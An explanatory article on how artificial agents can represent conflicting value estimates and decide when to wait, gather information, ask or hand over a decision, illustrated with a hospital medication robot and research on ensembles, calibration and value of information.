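# Artificial agents that defer action under conflicting value estimates

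## What does it mean for an agent to defer under conflicting value estimates?

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and language models that operate other software. Most agents assign each available action a number, called a value estimate, and take the action with the highest one. These estimates can be wrong, and an agent can have several that contradict one another. An agent with conflicting estimates defers if it does not commit to the contested action now. It might wait, look for more information, ask someone, pass the decision on or take a safer action.

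Deferral is partly an engineering problem, since someone has to write the rule that makes a robot stop and ask, and partly a philosophical one, because some disagreements between ratings are disagreements about what is good.

Suppose a hospital robot brings patients their medicine at night. A patient who had a painkiller earlier in the evening is in pain again. The robot can give a second dose, withhold it or page a nurse. Withholding has a value of 0. The robot has two estimates of the second dose's value, +8 and −6, and its evidence doesn't favour either. A robot that simply maximises the average estimate gives the dose, because the average is +1, which is more than 0.

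Many people would want the agent to page the nurse. Whether they are right depends on where the two estimates came from and what paging would achieve, and neither can be determined from the +1.

### Rewards, values and the pressure to act

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from feedback. The feedback is the *reward*, a single number the agent receives after each step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *value estimate*, written Q(a) for an action a, is a forecast of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows its policy from then on. On the ward, a second dose may bring a good reward within minutes, as the pain fades, and still have a low value because of its effect on the patient's breathing later that night.

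The total in question is usually a discounted one. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One way to read γ is as an allowance for the chance, 1 − γ at each step, that the whole interaction ends before the reward arrives. Either way, a standard agent pays a small price for every step of delay before anyone has said a word about whether delay is wise.

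Picking the policy with the highest expected total reward is a special case of a much older idea, the maximisation of *expected utility*. A utility is a number for how much reason there is to bring an outcome about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the expected utility of an option A is the sum, over its possible outcomes O, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

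EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

For the second dose that gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−6) = 1.

Maximising is not reckless in itself. The same encyclopedia entry gives a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that is a lot like the ward robot's. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth +100, death −100 and partial relief +90, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0 and A has 90, so a maximiser prescribes A. Jill should prescribe A even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs. If she instead chose the drug most likely to be best, she would prescribe B or C.

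Paging a nurse is like drug A in that the robot would never choose it with full knowledge. It would either give the dose or withhold it, and a page would waste the nurse's time. But Jill has a sensible estimate of the cautious option's value, and the robot does not. The value of a page depends on what the nurse knows, how quickly the nurse comes and what happens to the patient afterwards. An estimate based only on the interruption puts paging slightly below 0. Part of the problem of deferral is therefore to include waiting and asking among the agent's options and value them roughly correctly. The rest is harder, because in some conflicts it is doubtful that the two estimates should be averaged at all.

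The usual selection rule, "take the action with the highest Q", always returns an action. A lead of +1 over 0 is enough, as is a lead of 0.01, and exact ties are usually broken arbitrarily. The rule also ignores how much the underlying estimates disagree. Two estimates of +1 would lead to the same dose as estimates of +8 and −6, because both pairs average +1.

Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues (2018) object to this in *Better Safe than Sorry*. They argue that most leading algorithms are biased towards acting at every time step, even when the agent has little confidence in any action. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to produce the ratings or the policy, runs at a fixed frame rate and has to produce an action at each step. Designers often add a "No-Op", an action that does nothing, but the policy still has to select it over every other action, whereas they think inaction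 should be the default. For the ward robot, withholding is the No-Op, and it isn't selected because it scores 0 while acting scores 1.

They overreach in extending this to every real-world scenario. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the planning module of a self-driving car, which must select a trajectory at every time step. A car on a motorway keeps moving even if it selects nothing. Physical agents always do something, but designers can change whether they have to take the disputed action.

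A standard response to doubtful estimates in reinforcement learning is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action other than the top-rated one to learn how good it is. This works well in a video game, but on a hospital ward it would mean giving second doses to find out which patients react badly.

### Where the conflict comes from

At least four different stories would produce a +8 and a −6.

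In the simplest case, the robot does not know whether the patient had the first dose at six o'clock or at nine. A second dose is safe and brings hours of relief if the first was at six, but the two together are too much if it was at nine. Jill is also missing a fact. In both cases the fact would settle the choice, and quite possibly somebody on the ward already knows it.

In another case, the robot knows everything about the drug but too little about the patient's wishes. The dose will stop the pain and leave the patient groggy until noon. That is worth +8 to someone who wants to sleep, but it may well be worth −6 to someone whose daughter is arriving at seven. What a person wants is a fact, as is the time of the last dose, but it changes the goal as well as the forecast, and one particular person usually has the best evidence about it.

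*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives a simple version of this problem, in which an agent on a grid must find out which career it is meant to pursue. Money to the north is worth 10 if the right answer is "banker", and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 if it is "doctor". The agent can find out by going to its mother or father, but each turn reduces its reward by 0.1 whichever career is correct. Before asking, it gives each career a probability of one half. If it averaged over the two, it would value the money at 5 and the stethoscope at 0.5, before subtracting the penalty for each turn. It would then go north because the banker's payoff is larger, despite having no evidence that anyone wanted a banker.

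Moral theories can disagree even when the facts and the patient's wishes are clear. Suppose the patient is dying and asks for the second dose, which will ease the pain but probably bring death a few days sooner. A theory that considers only suffering might rate the dose at +8, while a theory with a strict rule against hastening death might rate it at −6. The robot's designers may have some confidence in both theories, and rereading the patient's chart will not resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this uncertainty about morality itself from uncertainty about what an action will cause, and treats it as an open question whether and how expected utility theory could cover it. With equal confidence in each theory, the expected value would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−6) = 1, but this calculation is meaningful only if both theories use the same units, and it is unclear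 that they do.

In the fourth story, the conflict lies in the patient's own values, not in a missing fact or a disagreement between theories. The patient cares about both relief and being awake for the family's visit, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. A weighting that favours relief yields +8, one that favours alertness yields −6, and both are reasonable. Engineers regularly face this kind of conflict and usually handle it by choosing weights. In the driving case that Wang describes, the planner adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and picks the trajectory with the best total. Engineers have tuned the weights in test scenarios so that the car drives well, but on Wang's account nobody claims that the weights express a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk among the people on the road. Fixing the weights removes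 the conflict from the calculation without settling what the weights should have been.

Wang distinguishes choices that are hard because information is missing from choices that are hard because of the values themselves. In the second kind, the options may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, deny that the second kind exists. They hold that there is a correct exchange rate between relief and alertness and that people simply don't know it. If they are right, the fourth story reduces to the first in theory, but this would make little practical difference to a robot because it would have no way to look up the rate.

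Real cases will often mix these. A robot can be unsure about both the time of the last dose and the patient's plans for the morning, and resolving one uncertainty may not resolve the other.

### Five ways of not committing

Accounts of what an agent can do instead of acting vary with the kind of agent. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) concerns language models that use software tools, and has the agent decide at each turn whether to act on the information it has, gather more evidence, ask for clarification or escalate to a person. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents ranging from those that operate computers to those that operate robots, describes a choice between acting, observing and asking. Another survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), describes policies that choose between answering, asking and abstaining. None of these lists includes waiting as a separate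 option, perhaps because a database, unlike a patient, changes little in twenty minutes. With waiting included, there are five forms of deferral: gathering evidence, asking, escalating, abstaining and waiting.

| Form of deferral | What the ward robot does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Holds on to the dose and checks the patient again in twenty minutes | Twenty more minutes of pain, if the dose was right |
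| Gathering information | Reads the drug chart and measures the patient's breathing | Time, and perhaps the patient's sleep |
| Asking | Pages the nurse to find out when the first dose was, then decides | Some of the nurse's attention |
| Handing over the decision | Pages the nurse to make the choice | More of the nurse's attention, and exposure to the nurse's mistakes |
| Taking a fallback action | Withholds the dose for the night | The whole +8, if that estimate was right |

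A robot that is waiting and a robot that has fallen back on withholding both do nothing, but the waiting robot has kept the decision open and will return to it. Asking and handing over both involve paging the nurse, but a robot that asks still has to make the choice itself. Asking is useful if the answer could change that choice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats a handover as worthwhile when the expert's expected loss plus the loss from making the query is smaller than the machine's own expected loss. The nurse therefore has to be a better judge of the case than the robot, by enough to make up for the interruption.

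Withholding, the fallback here, has the value 0 only because the scale starts there. It can still harm a patient, who may be left in severe pain until morning. In other settings the fallback is an action. A car, for example, might slow down and pull over. A robot that withholds a dose because it has concluded that the dose would do harm has already decided, so it is not deferring.

Which form of deferral fits depends largely on where the conflict came from. If the robot does not know when the first dose was given, it should probably read the chart or ask whoever was on shift. Waiting may also work if the patient's condition will soon show the answer. If the robot does not know whether the patient would rather sleep or be alert, the patient is a better guide than the chart, provided the patient is fit to answer. For the dying patient, neither sensors nor questions about dosage will resolve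 the conflict. The nurse could offer an opinion, but it would be one more moval view to put beside the others. However, a nurse or doctor may have the standing to decide, which is a reason to hand over the decision and not just ask for advice. Much the same applies to values with no exchange rate. Wang gives the example of researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers across the United States, where sending organs further helps the sickest patients but lengthens transport. The researchers could eliminate rules that did worse on every count, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

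These pairings are loose, and *Multimodal Embodied Agents* points out that uncertainty does not always justify stopping. An agent that is slightly unsure about a reversible action may as well try it, but the same doubt can be unacceptable before an irreversible one. Asking can prevent a failure, but an agent that asks whenever its confidence drops gives up the autonomy it was built for. The survey recommends that the agent consider what resources another observation would use, whether it is likely to resolve the ambiguity, how reversible the action is and what follows if the choice is wrong. On the ward these considerations mostly favour holding back, because nobody can take a dose back out of a patient, but the robot can still give a dose at four that it withheld at three.

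An agent can also defer in the wrong way. *Agents' Last Doubt* notes that agents sometimes ask the user for information already available in their environment. On the ward, the robot might wake the nurse to ask for something written in the chart. To avoid that, the robot needs a record of what its two estimates disagree about. Their average doesn't provide this, because it is +1 in all four stories.

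## How can an agent represent uncertainty and conflict in its value estimates?

An agent has to store more than the average of its estimates to keep a record of where they conflict. Researchers have tried storing a probability distribution over each value, a group of rival estimates, a distribution over outcomes, or a separate value for each objective. Each method preserves some kinds of conflict and loses others, as three versions of the ward robot's problem show. In all three, withholding the dose is worth 0.

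In one version, the robot knows that half of all patients like this one get relief worth +8 and half have a bad reaction worth −6, but nothing measurable beforehand predicts which. In another, the outcome depends entirely on whether the first dose was given at six o'clock (+8) or at nine (−6), and the robot doesn't know which. The last version is the conflict between relief and alertness. The dose will certainly bring both relief worth +8 and grogginess worth −6, which with equal weights again average to +1.

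Information about this patient would settle the choice only when the time is missing. That is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. The gamble is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which remains when the odds are fully known, so reading the chart would not change the even odds. The robot might turn the gamble down because it is averse to risk, but then it has decided, and waiting would not have helped. The conflict between relief and alertness is neither kind of uncertainty.

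### Values, returns and ensembles

A value is an expected total reward. The total that actually arrives, the *return*, can differ from it by luck. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write the return D from a state s as

D(s) = V(s) + ΔV(s)

where V is the expected return and ΔV is the deviation due to chance, which averages zero. If the agent knows exactly how its environment works, V is a fixed number and all the randomness is in ΔV. In the gamble, V is 1 and ΔV is either +7 or −7. If the environment is deterministic but unknown, ΔV is zero and all the uncertainty is about V, which is the robot's position when it doesn't know the time of the first dose.

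A distribution over values describes uncertainty about V. Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, give an early way to maintain one. They assume that the return from each action follows a normal distribution whose mean, μ, is the action's true value Q(a). The agent knows neither the mean nor the variance, so for each action in each state it stores four numbers, μ₀, λ, α and β, that describe its beliefs about both. Its best estimate of the value is μ₀, and its uncertainty about that estimate is

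Var(μ) = β / (λ(α − 1))

Roughly, β/(α − 1) is the variance of the returns themselves, and λ is the number of observations the belief is equivalent to. After 100 patients in the gamble, the returns still vary by 7 either way, a variance of 49, but the variance of the belief about their mean is only about 49/100. The robot is then sure that the mean is +1, to within about 0.7, and that no single patient will get a return of +1.

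Storing this distribution does not affect the agent's choices if it still picks the action with the highest μ₀. Dearden and colleagues point out that this greedy rule ignores uncertainty, and they consider two alternatives. One chooses each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. The other adds to each action's estimated value the expected gain from learning its true value.

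Their method also treats beliefs about different actions as independent, which they concede is probably false. This could mislead the ward robot if a half dose were also available. A first dose at nine would make both the full and the half dose harmful, but under independent beliefs one could be harmful and the other fine. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by sampling values for all the actions together from the agent's beliefs, so that values which depend on the same unknown fact can rise and fall together.

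*Distributional reinforcement learning* stores a distribution over returns instead, which is easily confused with uncertainty about the expected return. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. As an agent sees more flips, with equal numbers of heads and tails, its belief about the expected payoff narrows towards 0.5, while its distribution over returns ends up with half its mass at 0 and half at 1. For the ward robot, a distribution over returns describes the gamble perfectly. But if the robot learned from records that omitted the time of the first dose, it would end up with the same distribution, half at +8 and half at −6, even though the real problem was a missing fact.

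With neural networks, the usual way to approximate a distribution over values is an ensemble. Engineers train N networks separately, and each produces its own estimate Q_k(a). Their disagreement is the variance around their mean Q̄(a), a formula that *UNIQ* (2026) gives as

σ² = (1/N) Σ (Q_k(a) − Q̄(a))²

Two members with estimates of +8 and −6 have a variance of 49, or a spread of 7. If each member outputs a variance for the return as well as a mean, the ensemble can represent luck and ignorance separately. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the average of the members' variances as the aleatoric part (luck) and the variance of their means as the epistemic part (ignorance). In the gamble, both members output a mean of +1 and a variance of 49, so the aleatoric part is 49 and the epistemic part is 0. When the time is missing, one member outputs a mean of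 +8 and the other −6, both with zero variance, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 49. The total is the same in both cases, so the agent needs the split to tell whether the chart is worth reading. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) makes a similar split with ensembles in which each member learns a whole distribution of returns.

Many systems have an ensemble but ignore disagreement among its members. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, combine five value-learning algorithms, give more weight to those with smaller recent errors, and take the action with the highest weighted average. This may well be sensible in their Atari games, where they change the rules partway through. In the ward example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would combine the estimates of +8 and −6 into +2.4, and the robot would give the dose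 with even less hesitation.

### Several objectives and several weightings

None of this helps with relief and alertness. For that the agent needs a vector, a list with one value per objective:

Q(a) = (Q₁(a), Q₂(a), …)

The dose has the vector (+8, −6) and withholding has (0, 0). The dose is better for relief but worse for alertness, and keeping the two values separate preserves that conflict. To get a single number, the agent has to weight the objectives. If relief has weight w and alertness has 1 − w, the dose has a value of 8w − 6(1 − w) = 14w − 6, which is above 0, the value of withholding, when w is more than about 0.43.

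Designers who can't defend one exact weight may still be able to rule some out. Suppose they are confident only that neither objective should count for more than twice the other. The admissible weights on relief then run from 1/3 to 2/3, and the value of the dose ranges from −1.3 to +3.3. If they also agree that relief matters at least as much as alertness, the range narrows to between +1 and +3.3, which resolves the conflict without anyone choosing an exact weight. An agent could, for instance, act only when every admissible weighting favours the same action.

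Treating the weightings as members of an ensemble would be a mistake, because it would make conflict look like ignorance. Putting all the weight on relief gives +8 and putting it all on alertness gives −6, so the variance is 49, the same as when the robot didn't know the time of the first dose. A robot that reads spread as ignorance would consult the chart. Assigning a probability to each weighting causes the same problem, and averaging over them gives +1 again. The set may contain several weightings because the designers don't know the patient's exchange rate between relief and alertness, or because there isn't one, but the set alone doesn't show which.

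| What the robot stores about the dose | Known gamble | Missing time | Two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Distribution over values | +1 for certain | +8 or −6 | +1 for certain |
| Distribution over returns | +8 or −6 | +8 or −6 | +1 for certain |
| Ensemble of return distributions | Chance 49, ignorance 0 | Chance 0, ignorance 49 | Chance 0, ignorance 0 |
| One value per objective | +1 | +1 | +8 and −6 |

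In the first four rows, relief and alertness have equal, fixed weights. No row shows every kind of conflict, so an agent that must distinguish all three situations needs an ensemble of return distributions for each objective, along with a set of weightings.

### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

So far, the ensemble's members have disagreed whenever the robot faced unfamiliar inputs. *UNIQ* gives the standard view that members' estimates differ little on familiar inputs and widely on unfamiliar ones, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for measuring uncertainty in deep learning. But the members of a standard deep ensemble learn from the same data, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that their disagreement comes from the random settings at which training starts.

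Suppose ten networks learn from the records of a ward that never treated anyone with failing kidneys. A patient then arrives whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. All ten networks may extrapolate from the patients in those records and estimate the value of the second dose at close to +8. Their estimates would then have little spread but be badly wrong, because all ten networks learned from records that lack such patients.

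Osband and colleagues describe the extreme case of an agent that has never received any reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. They address this by adding a different random function, fixed in advance, to each member. Training cancels out this function where there is data but may not do so elsewhere, so the members are more likely to disagree where data is missing. They also criticise dropout, which needs less computation and estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network. They prove that the spread of its estimates is the same whether the network receives a set of data once or a thousand times.

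Whether the remedy works depends on which random functions the designers add. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-member ensemble on an artificial curve-fitting task in which the data came in separate clusters. The spread of the members' predictions collapsed in the gaps between clusters, both without added random functions and with the usual kind. The usual functions were nearly straight lines, so the data on either side of a gap largely fixed them in the middle. Functions built from random waves kept the uncertainty, which grew with distance from the data. The designers still have to choose how quickly the waves vary, and in doing so they assume how different two patients can be before data from one no longer helps with predictions about the other.

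Diaz-Bone and colleagues want agents to seek out uncertain situations to learn from them. If the spread of its value estimates collapses, such an agent misses a chance to explore, but a ward robot that relies on a wide spread to tell it when to hold back would give the dose.

Shared error is not limited to unfamiliar patients. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that when a model is biased, the standard methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that relied on these methods would attribute its own errors to chance and see no reason to gather more information.

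Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, measured how well current methods do. They kept the real inputs from 13 datasets but generated the outcomes themselves, which allowed them to calculate the correct uncertainty for each prediction. For squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty as

(variance of the plausible true values) + (their mean − the prediction)²

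The second term is the model's own bias, which disagreement between ensemble members doesn't measure. In a comparison of 17 methods across 312 tasks, the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty ranking and the correct one (1 is a perfect match) was between 0.42 and 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only between 0.16 and 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method tracked the variance term better than epistemic uncertainty as a whole.

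Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and checked whether their epistemic uncertainty rose for red ones. Most methods did well when the red wines were chemically far from the training data. When the comparison was limited to wines at matched distances, so that the reds were distinguished by an unusual combination of features, the ensembles scored highest, but only 0.67 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on both colours scored 0.95, so the data did contain enough information to tell them apart. The equivalent on the ward is a patient whose readings are each unremarkable but never occurred together in the training data.

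Researchers also disagree about whether the split into luck and ignorance works. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that no exact split is possible, and cites an ensemble of image classifiers whose two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) discusses similar results, with correlations of at least 0.88 on a standard set of images, but notes that a good method would also produce them if the noisy cases were the poorly understood ones. Wizgall and colleagues could check this on their own tasks, where the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true variance term had a correlation of 0.42, and the estimates from their standard neural-network ensemble had a correlation of 0.36. This suggests that the split can be informative, at least for predicting numbers from tables of data, though a robot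 shouldn't treat it as exact.

### Calibration

Confidence is useful to an agent only if it bears some relation to how often the agent is right. A confidence c is *calibrated* if, among all the cases in which c equals p, the agent is right in a fraction p of them:

Pr(correct | c = p) = p

If a ward robot is well calibrated and 70% confident that a second dose is safe for each of a hundred patients, about seventy of them should tolerate it. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

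Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all patients tolerate a second dose, a robot that is 50% confident about every patient is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish those who will tolerate it from those who won't. Researchers therefore also report how well confidence ranks cases. A common score, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

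Calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for a whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proves this with an agent that has two steps and is rightly 50% confident in each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance of finishing the task. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50% when they succeed on the same outcome and zero when they succeed on opposite outcomes.

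### How well do language-model agents know their chances?

Language models pose a particular difficulty, because a deployed model usually has no ensemble to disagree with it. The standard way of splitting uncertainty about an answer y to a question x is

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

Here θ stands for the model's internal settings, E is an average over the plausible settings, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average spread within each version of the model, and I is the disagreement between versions. A deployed model is a single version, so I is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that the formula then attributes all of the model's uncertainty to chance, including uncertainty about things it never learned.

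A simple alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. The same 2026 study tested this by having agents estimate, at every step, the probability that they would complete the task. This probability is a value estimate if success is worth 1 and failure 0. Two agents answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires looking up several facts, with at most six steps per question. Two others did simulated household chores in ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps. In the table, a gap is the stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

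| Agent and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.65 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates, but the evidence is much stronger in ALFWorld, where there were 512 runs with one model and 416 with the other. Gemini was more accurate than the other HotpotQA agent but worse calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B had an overall error of 0.13, but its errors were larger at the first step, where it was underconfident, and at the sixth, where it was overconfident.

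The study compared these estimates with a crude baseline that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld the baseline did much better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama. Successful runs there tend to finish early, so an agent still working near step 50 is probably failing, and the agents' forecasts didn't reflect that. Llama's score is worse than guessing, so its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, the step count helped little, and Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better.

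Adjusting the estimates afterwards is of limited help. When the researchers recalibrated Llama's estimates against actual outcomes, the calibration error fell to almost zero, but the AUROC rose only to 0.50, which is chance level. The adjusted forecast was practically the same for every run, so it did not help distinguish runs with different outcomes.

The long runs all came from small open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest agents now in use. But they do show why a confidence threshold can fail as a trigger for deferral. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how far an agent is from its goal, so the researchers could find the first step that set each agent back. On average, that step came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both agents were, on average, about 85% confident in that step, and at most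 one in ten of those runs went on to succeed.

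## When is it worth finding out more before acting?

An agent that knows what its estimates disagree about can calculate how much it would gain by settling the disagreement. Suppose again that the ward robot doesn't know whether the patient had the first dose at six o'clock or at nine. If it has to choose now, it gives the second dose, which is worth +1 on average. If it reads the chart first, it will give the dose after a six o'clock entry, for +8, and withhold it after a nine o'clock entry, for 0. The two entries are equally likely, so choosing after reading is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Reading the chart adds 4 − 1 = 3, so the robot should read it if the value lost by doing so is less than 3.

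This gain is the *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI = E[max Q(a)] − max E[Q(a)]

Here E is an average over the possible facts, and max means picking the best action. In the first term, the agent learns the facts and then picks an action. In the second, it picks the action with the best average without learning the facts first.

If half of all patients react badly and nothing predicts which ones, the dose is worth +1 whatever the robot reads, so both terms in the formula are 1 and the EVPI is 0. The EVPI is also 0 if the dose will certainly cause both relief and grogginess and the weights on them are fixed. It is positive only in the version of the problem where the chart would help.

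Free information can't lower an agent's expected result, because the agent could always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a version of the standard proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, assuming that asking changes what the agent knows but not its possible actions or their consequences. They also show that an agent gains nothing from asking if it would do the same thing whatever the answer.

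### Why a close call is not enough

The value of reading the chart depends on how sure the robot already is. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to the first dose having been given at six. The second dose has an average value of 14p − 6, which is positive when p is above about 0.43.

| Probability of six o'clock | Choice without the chart | Value of reading the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Withhold | 0.8 |
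| 43% | Tie | 3.4 |
| 50% | Give | 3.0 |
| 90% | Give | 0.6 |
| 99% | Give | 0.06 |

With the stakes fixed, the chart is worth most when the two options tie. But an agent shouldn't always defer when its top two ratings are close, because finding out more may add little. Suppose one option is worth either 5.1 or 4.9, with equal chances, and the other is worth 5.0 for certain. Both average 5.0. An agent that found out which value was right would get 5.1 half the time and 5.0 the other half, an average of 5.05, so the information is worth only 0.05.

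Fredkin's paradox is the American physicist Edward Fredkin's observation that people can struggle most over options that look about equally good, even though little then depends on the choice. An agent could spend effort on a decision in proportion to its importance, but estimating the importance also takes effort, and so does working out how much effort to spend on the estimate. A rough estimate is usually enough to end this regress. If an agent can quickly see that no more than 0.05 is at stake, it can pick either option without investigating further.

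Options can also look equal because large possible gains and losses cancel out. A dose equally likely to be worth +6 or −6 ties with withholding it, but checking first is worth 3. A check can be worthwhile even when one option is clearly ahead. If the dose is equally likely to be worth +20 or −10, it leads by 5 on average, but a check would avoid a loss of 10 half the time, so it is worth 5. The value of a check depends on whether its result could change the choice and how much better the new choice would be.

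A fixed confidence threshold has the same weakness. If reading the chart lowers the payoff by 1, the robot should read it when p is between 12.5% and about 83%. If the possible gain and loss were both ten times larger, the range would widen to between about 1% and 98%. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise confidence thresholds because they are brittle and need tuning for each task. Their alternative for language-model agents weighs the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it, so the same method can be used for a casual game and a medical diagnosis.

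### Choosing what to find out

Dearden and colleagues built the value of information into the way an agent selects actions. For each action, their method calculates the gain from learning its true value, q. There are two cases in which this knowledge changes the choice:

- The action is currently the best, but q turns out to be lower than the average value of the runner-up. The agent switches to the runner-up and gains the difference.
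- The action is not currently the best, but q turns out to be higher than the average value of the leader. The agent switches to this action and again gains the difference.

In every other case the gain is zero. Averaging the gain over the agent's beliefs about q gives the action's value of perfect information, VPI(a), and the agent takes the action with the highest

E[Q(a)] + VPI(a)

For the second dose this is 1 + 3 = 4. Withholding has a known value, so its total is 0 + 0 = 0. The robot gives the dose, and its uncertainty has made it keener to do so! This happens because the method assumes that an agent learns about an action by taking it. That suits a maze. In one with 264 states, where the agent had to collect flags on its way to a goal, the best version of the method earned an average of 818 in the first 20,000 steps, against 269 for the strongest rival. (In a much smaller test, a chain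 of six states, an older method did better.)

In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) tested a related method in a maze where a trap carried a penalty of 10 and a flag earned 1. Their agents entered the trap a few times and then avoided it, because by then its value was probably bad. Learning by trial is reasonable for a trap in a maze, but not for an overdose. The value of information leads an agent to defer only if the agent has another way to learn, such as reading the chart, and treats it as a separate action. Here, reading the chart is worth 4 minus any penalty for reading it, compared with 1 for giving the dose immediately.

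In other designs, the agent has to pay for feedback. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a reward after every action but see it only if they pay a fixed fee. An ideal agent would pay when the expected value of what it might learn exceeds the fee. That value grows with the number of future decisions the information will affect, so information is usually worth more the earlier the agent gets it. In the simplest setting, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, the best plan is to pay for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that declines to pay learns nothing and has less time left to use anything it might learn later.

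Some rewards are never worth the effort of observing because knowing them could not improve the agent's choices. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess. Every game passes through it exactly once, so knowing its reward could not help a player choose between moves. Other rewards would be useful to know, but the agent has no way to observe them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers environments in which some rewards may never be observable, whatever the agent does.

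*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to choosing which questions to ask an expert. In its opening example, a robot has only four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The grid holds four items, and the robot has two sensible routes. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn rather than all four items.

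One method finds the two plausible policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that should reveal most about that difference. In tests, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, they fell short of the best achievable score by 2.4 and 2.2 in the two versions of the task. With three other ways of choosing questions, the shortfalls ranged from 11.8 to 17.5. The robots that did better did not necessarily learn the rewards more accurately overall, because their questions concentrated on the parts that affected the route. The method took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the others. On other standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questioning in a few.

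Language models are not yet good at telling which facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering staff. A simulated operator knew several facts that were missing from the records and revealed them only in reply to specific questions. For each fact, software calculated how far the safest possible plan could still fall short if the planner didn't know whether the fact was true. This is a worst-case measure, whereas the EVPI is an average, but both are zero if the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

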